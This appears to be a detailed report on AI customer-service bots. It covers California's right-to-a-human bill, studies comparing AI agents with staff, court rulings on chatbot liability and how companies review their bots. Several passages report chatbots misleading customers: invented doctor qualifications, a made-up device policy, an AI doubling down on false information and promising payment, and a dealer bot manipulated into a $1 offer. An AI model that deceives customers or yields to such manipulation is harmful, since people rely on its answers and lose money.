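The wages companies pay for extra staff are income for workers, and a telecommunications workers' union, Communications Workers of America District 9, sponsored AB 1609. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists ten supporters: that union, eight other labor organizations and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group. None is a consumer association. The 22 listed opponents are mostly trade associations, including those of bankers, insurers and debt collectors. The Assembly first passed the bill by 56 votes to 16 and approved the final version by 58 to 18.

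The union was open about its interest, telling lawmakers that AI customer service tools frustrate consumers and risk displacing workers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that many customer service jobs pay well and don't require a college degree.

This interest is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, but it doesn't make the union's claims about customers false, any more than the prospect of lower costs makes the opponents' claims false. The complaints that the CFPB and the Chinese consumer associations collected describe the same problems. The union's interest may also have influenced its choice of remedy, because a duty to supply people supports jobs even when those people solve nothing, whereas a company could meet a duty to solve problems with good software.

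If protecting union jobs was the main goal, though, the law does it badly. Companies can use contractors, and the law doesn't require those contractors to be in California or even in the United States. It also exempts phone services that comply with the state regulator's rules, so the union gained less in its own industry than one might expect given that it sponsored the law.

### How AI support agents compare with people

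The strength of the first premise depends on how well software serves customers compared with people. Four studies published in 2026 compare the two directly, though one is about sales.

| Study | What it compared | Time or cost | Result for the customer | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Alibaba) | AI supervised by people, against people alone, on standard chats | Chats 16.8% shorter | No clear change in repeat contacts | −0.41 on a 5-point scale |
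| Borovkov and colleagues (T-Tech) | AI that defers to staff when unsure, against staff alone | 39% less staff time | No significant difference in correctness | Not reported |
| Gupta and colleagues (Nubank) | Five AI support agents, against expert staff | Not compared | Not compared | About 1 to 10 points lower in four areas, with a larger gap in debt management |
| Tannenbaum (online sales) | AI seller, against human sellers | $0.06 against $3.40 per conversation | Sales not significantly different | No significant difference |

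The Alibaba figures come from the randomized part of the trial, so they are stronger evidence than the earlier breakdown by type of escalation. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings for chats that the AI finished alone probably reflect the AI's communication style, not a failure to solve problems. Customers rated only 17% of chats, although that share was similar in both groups. Across all chats, including the difficult ones that people always handled, service was 3.2% faster and ratings didn't clearly change.

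In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tested their company's system on about 15,000 customers per group. A second model estimated whether each important step was right, and the system passed doubtful steps to a person. Raters scored how correctly cases had been resolved without knowing which group they came from. The system completed 45% of sessions without staff, but that includes sessions where the customer stopped replying. If the customer wrote again later, the company counted a new session. Some of the 45% may therefore be sessions in which the customer gave up.

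Researchers at Nubank randomized customers between versions of the AI, but not between the AI and people. They measured satisfaction by net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. For questions about card delivery, the new AI scored 37 points higher than earlier versions and 10 points lower than expert staff. Staff took over when the AI had low confidence, so they probably got harder cases and more annoyed customers. If so, the true gap between the AI and staff is larger than 10 points. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending more hard cases to people, which lowers the share that the AI handles alone.

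*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the most favorable result for software, even though the AI told visitors it was an AI. The satisfaction result is based on 9,600 ratings. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of the AI's messages, compared with 0.56% for a general-purpose model in the same role. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the product, and someone asking which shoes to buy is easier to please than someone disputing a charge.

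On this evidence, good AI support agents resolve routine problems about as well as people do, though customers often like them somewhat less. But in all three customer service studies, people took over when the software was failing or unsure. The results support automated service when a person can take over, but they can't show how customers would fare otherwise.

Companies can also use AI to help human representatives. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an earlier experiment at Alibaba, found that the effect varied among representatives, with one fifth replying about 12% faster and another fifth seeing no such gain. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, covers a similar randomized experiment by Zhang and Narayandas. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI help worked poorly when customers were contacting the company about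 an earlier service failure, as the customer with the $35 fee is doing.

*Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered study due to finish on October 31, 2026, may offer a fairer comparison of AI and human agents. Hired students play customers with scripted problems, and a fixed procedure assigns the problems to AI or to human agents so that neither gets the easier cases.

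### If software becomes the better helper

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *Digital fairness* against a general right to human contact, on the grounds that automated tools are becoming more reliable and that the right would impose costs "without demonstrable consumer benefit". It also says that many businesses already let customers speak to a person on request. For those businesses, the extra cost should be small.

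A right to reach a human could still help customers even if software eventually solved more problems than people do. Suppose software solves 95% of problems and people solve 90%. Of 1,000 customers, the software leaves 50 without a solution. People would solve 45 of those cases if they did as well on them as on any others, but none if they failed on the same cases as the software. The value of the right therefore depends on how much the failures overlap. Customers who skip the software would do worse on average, which is a reason to encourage them to try it first, but not to remove the option of reaching a person.

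Better software also makes the right cheaper to provide. If only 5% of customers still needed a person, the rush of 900 cases an hour would fall to 45, and about 7 people could handle it instead of 134.

The premise about incentives doesn't weaken as software improves, because a more capable system may serve the company's goals better. When Tannenbaum's sales AI was trained without its data on constraints, it scored slightly higher at selling in simulations (7.13 out of 10, up from 7.01), but its score on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, which test whether an agent follows a shop's service policy, dropped from 73% to 58%.

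Average results may also obscure customers whom software serves badly. An older person who rarely uses chat windows, or someone whose speech a voice system can't understand, may still need a person when most customers no longer do. The studies above report overall results, so they can't show how large these groups are. A person is also not always the better option for disabled customers. A deaf customer may do well with a text chatbot and get nothing from a right to a human that the company satisfies with a phone call. The choice of channel matters more to her, and AB 1609 leaves it to the company.

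The evidence favors letting distressed customers choose a human early. The Alibaba trial showed that human agents often can't rescue a chat once the customer is angry, so a right that begins only after the software has failed may come too late. A survey in *Customer Service Operations* (2026) also found that customers strongly dislike being transferred without any context.

Choice may have value of its own. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a person, and the researchers then gave some of them the opposite. The AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it. A five-minute chat about a memory is very different from a dispute with a bank, but the result suggests that even excellent software may not comfort a customer who has no alternative. The experience also shifted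 the preferences of people who hadn't chosen AI, so some of today's reluctance may fade with use.

A company could use software that detects distress, such as the routing agent in *Helping Customers in Distress*, to offer many distressed customers a person before they ask for one or become angry.

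## Who is liable for a chatbot's wrong answer

A right to a human helps a customer who can see that the software has failed her, but a confident wrong answer gives her no reason to ask for anyone. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells her that a card payment counts as on time if it arrives by the 5th. She pays on the 4th, the real deadline was the 3rd, and the bank charges her $35. She may want the bank to pay for the mistake, but the law splits that demand into four questions:

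- Is the bank answerable for what its chatbot wrote?
- Did the answer become part of a contract, so that the bank must keep to it?
- Was it a misleading commercial practice, which a regulator or a consumer association can stop?
- Does the company that built the chatbot have to pay?

A bank may be liable for a statement even if it never became a contract, and a consumer association may get a practice banned without any customer receiving money.

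### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could still apply for the reduced fare by filling out a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

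The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page on the airline's site, which gave a different rule. Under that rule, the airline would not consider requests after travel was complete.

Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day for $794.98 (all amounts in this case are Canadian) and the return flight five days later for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17 and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. In February 2023 a human representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

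Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description often misattributed to the airline. The argument was weak because companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

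Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. Moffatt had to show that each of its five elements was more likely true than not.

| Element | Why the tribunal found it proven |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It was providing a service to a consumer |
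| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own webpage contradicted it |
| The airline was careless | It couldn't explain why the webpage deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer can't know which part of a website is accurate |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

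The finding of carelessness had the least evidence behind it. Air Canada didn't describe how its chatbot worked, and the ruling mentions no evidence of how the airline checked its answers. A company that could show it tested its chatbot regularly might have a stronger defense. The chat also took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the answer in advance. If so, the most famous ruling on AI chatbots concerns a scripted one, and carelessness would be harder to establish for an answer nobody wrote.

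Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in total. On the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher. Moffatt overpaid the base fares by $315 and $301, plus tax at 5% and 13%:

315 × 1.05 + 301 × 1.13 = $670.88

The tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. One of them led it to change a subtraction that Moffatt had done correctly.

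The ruling doesn't bind any other tribunal or court. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to McKeen's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* (2024), and Rivers decided this one from documents, without a hearing. Air Canada also said that its tariff, the airline's standard conditions, protected it, but never supplied the relevant text, so whether written terms can defeat such a claim is still open. CBA National's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that small-claims courts probably won't write the eventual rules on AI and corporate liability.

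### A German clinic's invented specialists

A higher court has since reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot that did use AI. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on May 12, 2026. In April 2025 the chatbot on Aesthetify's website answered three questions about the qualifications of the two doctors who run the company. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine, and in aesthetic treatments, and ended each answer by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist.

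After a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then had the software set to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from replies. But it refused to pay the association's costs of €260 or to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind them. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which were accurate on this point. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool that Aesthetify used to communicate with potential patients, and that its answers were the company's own conduct even if the source texts were accurate. It relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated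 contracts assembled by software as the act of the business that ran the software.

The court also reasoned that Aesthetify must have had control over the chatbot because it fixed the problem so easily. This is the weaker part of the judgment, because blocking one word after a complaint is much easier than predicting every false answer. But the court added that the company should have foreseen this particular question, since people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know a doctor's qualifications.

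The order bans the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and requires Aesthetify to pay the €260. No patient received compensation, because the association was suing to stop the practice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the two decisions as signs that courts are effectively holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without fault. That describes the German judgment better than the Canadian one, because the association, unlike Moffatt, didn't have to prove carelessness.

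The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

Moffatt won damages for a careless statement rather than the enforcement of a promise, and the two can be worth different amounts. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a customer $100 off a $400 television, and the shop then charges her the full price. If the offer is a binding contract, the shop owes her $100. If it is only a misrepresentation, damages are meant to put her where she would have been without it. She has lost $20 if she would otherwise have bought the same television elsewhere for $380, and nothing if she would have paid $400 anyway. In Moffatt's case the difference probably mattered little, because passengers who asked in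 time could get the reduced fare.

The clearest ruling on a chatbot's promise comes from China. In 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI application about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it replied that the information was correct, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) gives a detailed account of the decision.

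The court held that an AI can't make a binding declaration, because Chinese law doesn't recognize it as a person. It also found that the AI hadn't acted as the company's agent, representative or messenger, and that nothing suggested the company had set it up to promise compensation. The court also thought the user couldn't reasonably rely on such a promise, because the output of generative AI is so uncertain.

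The court then considered whether the company was at fault for the false information. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used the accuracy measures common in the industry. The court said that checking every answer was not technically feasible for an application that takes questions on any subject. It dismissed the claim, also noting that the user had suffered no actual harm.

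Much of this reasoning doesn't carry over to customer service. A shop's AI support agent answers a limited range of questions about the shop's own goods and rules, so the shop can test its answers far more thoroughly. The shop also sets it up to discuss refunds and may let it issue them. A court could fairly easily find that the company was using the software to carry out its intentions, an element missing from the Hangzhou case. The Hangzhou ruling is consistent with the China Consumers Association's view that the output of a company's own AI is part of its service.

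Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a person and a company's software can form a contract even if no employee knows about it. It is harder to decide whether a particular message was an offer that the company had empowered the software to make. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply apparent authority, the rule that binds a company when its own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that a representative may agree to something. Limits on the representative's authority generally make no difference if the customer doesn't know about them. Strictly speaking, a legal agent has to be a person, so a court would need to stretch the rule or treat the chatbot's message as the company's own.

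A dispute in Utah shows what such a court would have to decide. Robert Brown says his home warranty company's chatbot promised him $3,000 for a faulty air conditioner, but the company refused to pay, according to Moneywise's *'How's that my fault?'*. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the customer gave something in return or suffered a loss by relying on it. Brown could argue that the chatbot was deciding a claim under the warranty he had already bought. If he ordered a new unit because of the promise, he could also argue that he relied on it.

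British customers may have a simpler claim when they buy a service. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, anything a business says or writes to a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy or when making a later decision about the service. The customer who timed her card payment by the chatbot's answer made a later decision of this kind. Courts don't yet appear to have applied this rule to a chatbot, but its wording doesn't depend on who or what wrote the message.

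### What regulators treat as misleading

Under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, a single wrong answer to one customer can count as a misleading practice. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case (C-388/13) in which UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had given a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so that he paid about €18 more than he needed to. The Court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was unintentional, affected only one person, and concerned a date he could have found himself. The reasoning closely fits a chatbot's wrong answer, although UPC's mistake didn't involve a chatbot. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation.

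In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. When customers ask about prices, products or their rights, businesses must answer accurately. The authority expects them to test an agent before using it and to have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly. If an agent keeps misstating cancellation rights, for example, the business should quickly change the agent's instructions or workflow.

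The maximum fine for breaking consumer law is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the company may also have to compensate customers. The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, so a court could disagree with parts of it. But the guidance makes it hard for a British company to claim that it didn't know what the regulator expected.

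The authority can fine a company for misleading customers, but private law decides most individual claims for damages. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues opinions on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the statement concluded that a company may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if the company has adopted, authorized or held out the output as its own. A shop that puts its logo on a chatbot and invites customers to ask it about refunds has probably done so.

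Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* lists three factors from the taskforce's draft that could matter: whether the reply was autonomous or set in advance, whether customers could tell they were dealing with a chatbot, and whether the chatbot was well known to hallucinate. The last factor could help either side. If a chatbot often invents answers, the company looks more careless for using it, but a customer who knows this has less reason to believe its answers. The company will usually know much more about its chatbot's errors than the customer does.

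Australia has decided that it doesn't need a special law. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found that the ban on misleading or deceptive conduct, the guarantees that come with purchases and the product safety rules already apply to AI goods and services, according to Clayton Utz's *Fitness for purpose in a different sense*. The ban covers honest mistakes as well as careless ones, so an Australian customer in Moffatt's position wouldn't have to prove that the airline had failed to check its chatbot.

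### Whether the supplier has to pay

Companies often rent or commission their chatbots, and the supplier may have caused the error. The company the customer dealt with is usually still liable, and it can't refer her to the developer instead. The Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for the work of the firm that had built its chatbot.

The shop may then try to recover its loss from the supplier. The contract between them will often settle who bears the risk, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes. If a small shop accepted a large supplier's standard terms, those terms may exclude most of the supplier's liability. Even without such a clause, the shop would have to show that the error was caused by the supplier's software and not by an outdated document the shop had provided.

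A customer who sued the supplier directly would find it hard to win. The UK taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The customer could argue that the harm was foreseeable, because it is widely known in the industry that language models sometimes give false answers. But English courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no dealings with the defendant.

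Product liability, which requires no proof of fault, rarely helps either. In the UK it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, and the Hangzhou court classified generative AI as a service. A new EU directive does count software as a product, but it applies only to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer couldn't use it to recover a late fee or an air fare.

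California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the blame. A shop could therefore still point to its vendor's mistakes.

The table shows how far the four questions have been answered in each legal system. Only the entries for British Columbia, Germany and China come from rulings on chatbots.

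| | Is the company answerable? | Is the promise binding? | Is it a misleading practice? | Does the supplier pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Yes, if careless | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |
| Germany | Yes, subject to appeal | Not decided | Yes, subject to appeal | Not decided, but using an outside developer is no defense |
| China | For a general-purpose chatbot, only if at fault | Not for a general-purpose chatbot | Not decided | The developer was the defendant and won |
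| England | Probably, if it presents the answer as its own | Possibly, for services | Yes, according to the regulator | Rarely to the customer |
| Australia | Yes, under general consumer law | Depends on contract law | Yes, under general consumer law | Possibly, for faulty or unsafe goods |
| United States | Probably, but no similar ruling by June 2026 | Possibly | Probably, under general bans on deception | Depends on fault and contract |

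### Disclaimers and links

Many chatbots carry a notice such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The Hangzhou court counted warnings like this in the developer's favor. The Hamm court rejected Aesthetify's argument that patients know chatbots are unreliable without being told. It found no evidence that people generally distrust chatbots' answers, and thought that many trust a computer more than a person. It added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers not to believe the answers.

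The two courts can both be right. Someone who asks a general chatbot about every subject can expect some errors, but a customer who asks a bank's chatbot about the bank's payment deadline is using the channel the bank provides for that question. If a general warning were enough to avoid liability, the bank could save money by answering through software and leave customers to pay for the mistakes.

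A specific warning is more likely to work. For example, a chatbot could display "This chat can't approve refunds. A refund is final only when you receive a confirmation email", so that the customer knows which statement not to trust and what to wait for. Under the UK rule on services, a statement that becomes a term of the contract is subject to any qualification the business made on the same occasion. A notice next to the answer might therefore count as a qualification, but one that appears only in the terms of use probably wouldn't.

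Companies can also point out, as Air Canada did, that the correct rule was one click away. The best argument against this defense is that the company can prevent the mistake with less effort than its customers can. If 10,000 customers a year each spent three minutes checking an answer about refunds against the policy, they would spend 500 hours in total, while an employee could correct a scripted answer in a few minutes. An AI support agent's errors are harder to correct because they vary, but the company can still test for them and read the transcripts, which no single customer can do.

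The link would matter more if the customer had opened it. Someone who reads two conflicting rules on the same website and picks the more favorable one without asking which applies isn't relying on the chatbot in quite the same way. Rivers didn't say whether Moffatt had read the linked page.

### Offers that are too good to be true

In 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. HotHardware's *Airline Ordered To Pay Passenger Attending Funeral After Chatbot Lies About Fare* mentions the incident alongside Moffatt's case. A claim for the car would almost certainly have failed, because a seller isn't bound by an offer the buyer knows is a mistake.

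In 2005 Singapore's highest court ruled against six buyers who had ordered 1,606 laser printers online at $66 each, because they had realized that the price was an error. The correct price was $3,854. The same reasoning would defeat a claim by someone who coaxes a chatbot into an absurd offer, and his own messages would prove what he was doing. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions.

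Liability is hard to judge when a chatbot's offer is generous but believable. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* uses the example of a chatbot that offered a customer 80% off, after which the customer placed an order worth over £8,000. Someone asked a British legal advice forum what to do about it in February 2026. Shops sometimes sell old stock at 80% off, so a customer who only asked for a discount code might reasonably believe the offer. A customer who spent an hour pressing the chatbot for a bigger discount would have a much weaker case. According to King of Computer Media's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026), the company refunded the order, so we don't know how a court would have ruled.

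### Refunds the software had no authority to give

Suppose a shop has told its AI support agent never to refund more than $50, but the agent promises a customer $200. If $200 is a normal refund for what she bought, the doctrine of apparent authority would favor her, because the shop put the agent in charge of refunds and didn't tell her about the limit. The doctrine would favor the shop if she had read a notice that only staff can approve refunds above $50.

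The customer has a stronger case once she has received the money. Courts in common-law countries generally let people recover mistaken payments, unless the recipient has since changed her position in good faith, for example by spending the money on something she wouldn't otherwise have bought. The customer could also argue that there was no mistake, because the shop had let the agent both decide on refunds and issue them. The shop would easily win if she had lied, for instance by claiming that a manager had already approved the refund. In practice, few companies will sue a customer over $150.

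### Wrong answers that cost nothing

A customer who was misled but lost nothing can't win a claim like Moffatt's, because loss is one of the five elements. The Hangzhou user had the same problem. Regulators and consumer associations don't need a loss to act. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, for example, won without identifying any patient who had booked a treatment because of the false titles.

Some wrong answers leave the customer's original rights intact. If she paid on time and the bank's chatbot wrongly says that a $35 late fee is correct, the bank still owes her the $35, and she doesn't need to sue over the chatbot's statement. The answer harms her if she believes it and misses a deadline for disputing the fee, such as the 60-day limit under the Fair Credit Billing Act, because she then loses the claim she could have made.

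### Why so few cases reach a ruling

DLA Piper found no American decision similar to Moffatt's as of June 2026, although hundreds of millions of people have used company chatbots. The main reason is probably money. Moffatt paid $125 in tribunal fees, which the airline had to repay only because Moffatt won. A customer with a $35 claim and the same fees would gain $35 by winning and lose $125 by losing, so she would need a better than 78% chance of success just to break even:

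125 / (125 + 35) ≈ 78%

For a claim the size of Moffatt's, a 16% chance would be enough. Neither figure includes her time, and Moffatt's dispute took 15 months from the first application to the ruling.

Companies have good reasons to settle the strong claims that remain. Paying $650 costs less than hiring a lawyer, and it avoids publicity and a ruling that other customers could cite. In CBA National's article, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman wondered whether Air Canada would have been better off settling, though he noted that it might have tried. The published rulings may therefore come mostly from disputes in which the company was unusually unwilling to settle or one side wanted to test the law. That makes them a poor guide to how often customers get their money back.

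Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court in the United States. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and bind only the two sides, so later customers can't rely on an earlier customer's win. Consumer associations can avoid most of these obstacles where the law lets them sue. They have lawyers and can question the chatbot themselves, so they don't have to wait for a harmed customer who kept the transcript.

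Many customers can't prove what the chatbot told them because they close the chat before they learn that the answer was wrong, and asking again may produce a different reply. Moffatt had a screenshot. Without it, Moffatt would have had to rely on memory to dispute a webpage that stated the opposite rule.

A customer who might need to make a claim should save the whole conversation with its date, including her own questions. A company may argue that she coaxed the answer out of the software, and the best reply is a record showing that she asked a plain question. She also needs to show that she acted on the answer. Moffatt booked the first flight on the same day as the chat and applied for the refund within a week, which was consistent with having relied on the answer. She also needs evidence of how much she lost, such as a receipt and the price she would otherwise have paid.

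If a customer has no copy of her chat, the company may still have one. In the EU and the UK, she can demand the personal data that a company holds about her, which normally includes her chats, and the company generally has a month to respond. If the case reaches a tribunal and the company withholds evidence without a good reason, the tribunal may assume that the evidence would have hurt the company. Rivers made this assumption when Air Canada denied Moffatt's figures but offered none of its own. He accepted $380 as the bereavement fare based on what Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

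## How well companies and regulators check these systems

Moffatt needed a screenshot to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had written. A company usually has its own record of every chat and could find a wrong answer before more customers rely on it. Systems can be checked through internal review by the company or through public oversight by an authority, which might, for instance, examine the company's records, test its service or sue it. Companies describe their internal review more often than they publish the findings. Authorities have issued plenty of warnings and guidance, but it is hard to find a case in which one penalized a company for what its customer service bot did.

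### What internal review can catch

The oldest method is to read a sample of conversations. Suppose a company handles 10,000 chats a month, and its software gives 10 customers the wrong deadline for a refund. An employee who reads 200 chats, at three minutes each, spends 10 hours and covers 2% of the total. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 10 is only about 18%:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

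At that rate, the first one takes five or six months on average to turn up, and the employee will notice the mistake only if they know the right deadline. Even if all 200 chats are free of errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 customers a month. A company gets more from the same 10 hours by reading chats where a mistake would be expensive, such as disputes, or where the customer came back about the same problem.

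A second language model can grade all 10,000 chats. Suppose 100 of them contain a serious mistake, and the grader catches 80 of those but also flags 5% of the good chats. Staff then have 575 chats to read, of which 80 are bad. If they read 575 chats at random, they would find about six bad ones. The 20 bad chats that the grader misses may have something in common. For example, if the grader works from the same outdated policy document as the AI support agent, it will approve every answer based on that document.

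Graders are less reliable at judging empathy and frustration, as the project on distressed customers showed. Facts are easier to check because ordinary software can compare the conversation with the company's records. If an agent has told a customer that her $35 refund is on its way, the software can check whether anyone issued it.

Some companies have staff approve refunds above a certain amount. This protects the company's money, but it catches only refunds that should not be granted. An agent that wrongly refuses to return a $35 fee doesn't create an approval request, so the approver never sees the case. Approval can also become a formality. Someone who handles 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and if 98% are correct, she is looking for four bad ones a day.

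Incident reporting begins after someone finds a mistake. Staff record what happened, look for the cause, and search the transcripts for other customers who got the same answer. The search helps customers who don't know their answer was wrong. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for high-risk systems. Ordinary customer service bots generally aren't in that category, so companies mostly decide for themselves what to log and whom to tell.

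There is little public evidence on what share of errors any of these methods catches. The low rate of unsupported claims in Tannenbaum's sales study, for instance, includes only those the auditors found. A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss in two fairly cheap ways. It can plant 50 false answers among the transcripts and count how many the reviewers flag, or it can have two reviewers check the same chats separately. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 are still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of mistake.

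### Companies that changed course

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its employees' union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reported that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls went up. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* described managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

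The bank gave in that August and reversed the 45 job cuts. Its spokesperson said the assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* in techpartner.news. The bank apologized, let the affected employees choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving, and said it was reviewing its internal processes. It also confirmed the mistake to Information Age, which reported it in *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts, admits error*.

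In its statement, the bank admits a bad staffing decision but doesn't mention a fault in the bot. Rising call volumes don't prove the bot was faulty. If demand grew by 3,000 calls a week while the bot handled 2,000, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank could have tested the bot before announcing the cuts, when it would have been much cheaper to do so, by sending it a random share of callers for a few weeks and checking whether fewer of them than of other callers ended up with a person.

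Klarna, the Swedish payments company, published unusually detailed results for its AI assistant in February 2024. It said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human representatives and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight, which had lowered quality. The company began recruiting human representatives so that customers could always reach one.

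Klarna kept using the software, however. In November 2025 it said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the supposed reversal. The main change was the promise that a person would be available. None of the figures from 2024 pointed to a problem with quality. Either quality declined later, or averages over millions of simple questions hid the cases that went badly.

In April 2025, the AI coding tool Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to support, and a bot using the name "Sam" replied by email that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Users shared the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were canceling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized publicly and blamed the logouts on a change meant to make sessions more secure. He said the company had refunded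 the user and would label AI replies to support emails. Reviewing a sample of replies would have been a poor defense, because the false answer spread within hours. A rule that sent questions about an unexplained new fault to a person might have worked.

Two of the best-documented failures of 2026 involved PayPal and Aesthetify, a German clinic. PayPal's assistant kept giving Amy Pollick the same reply, a fault that a program checking for identical consecutive replies could have caught. Aesthetify corrected its chatbot only after a consumer association sent it a warning letter.

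In all these cases except Klarna's, outsiders or employees made the problem public before the company did. The public record therefore offers very little support for relying on internal review alone. It doesn't show that internal review usually fails, because outsiders don't hear about the mistakes that companies find and fix themselves.

### The CFPB's warning and its retreat

When the CFPB published its chatbot study in June 2023, it said it was actively monitoring the market, and in a blog post it said it would "use all the available tools to prevent consumer harm". It also noted that it had repeatedly treated wrong answers from human representatives as possible violations of the law, which suggested that it would treat a chatbot's wrong answers the same way.

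In October 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an advisory opinion, a formal statement of how it read the law, in the Federal Register. Section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act requires banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts "in a timely manner". The bureau concluded that a bank could violate this by making customers deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand them, by using software that fails to recognize such a request, or by giving inaccurate answers, such as the wrong amount for a fee.

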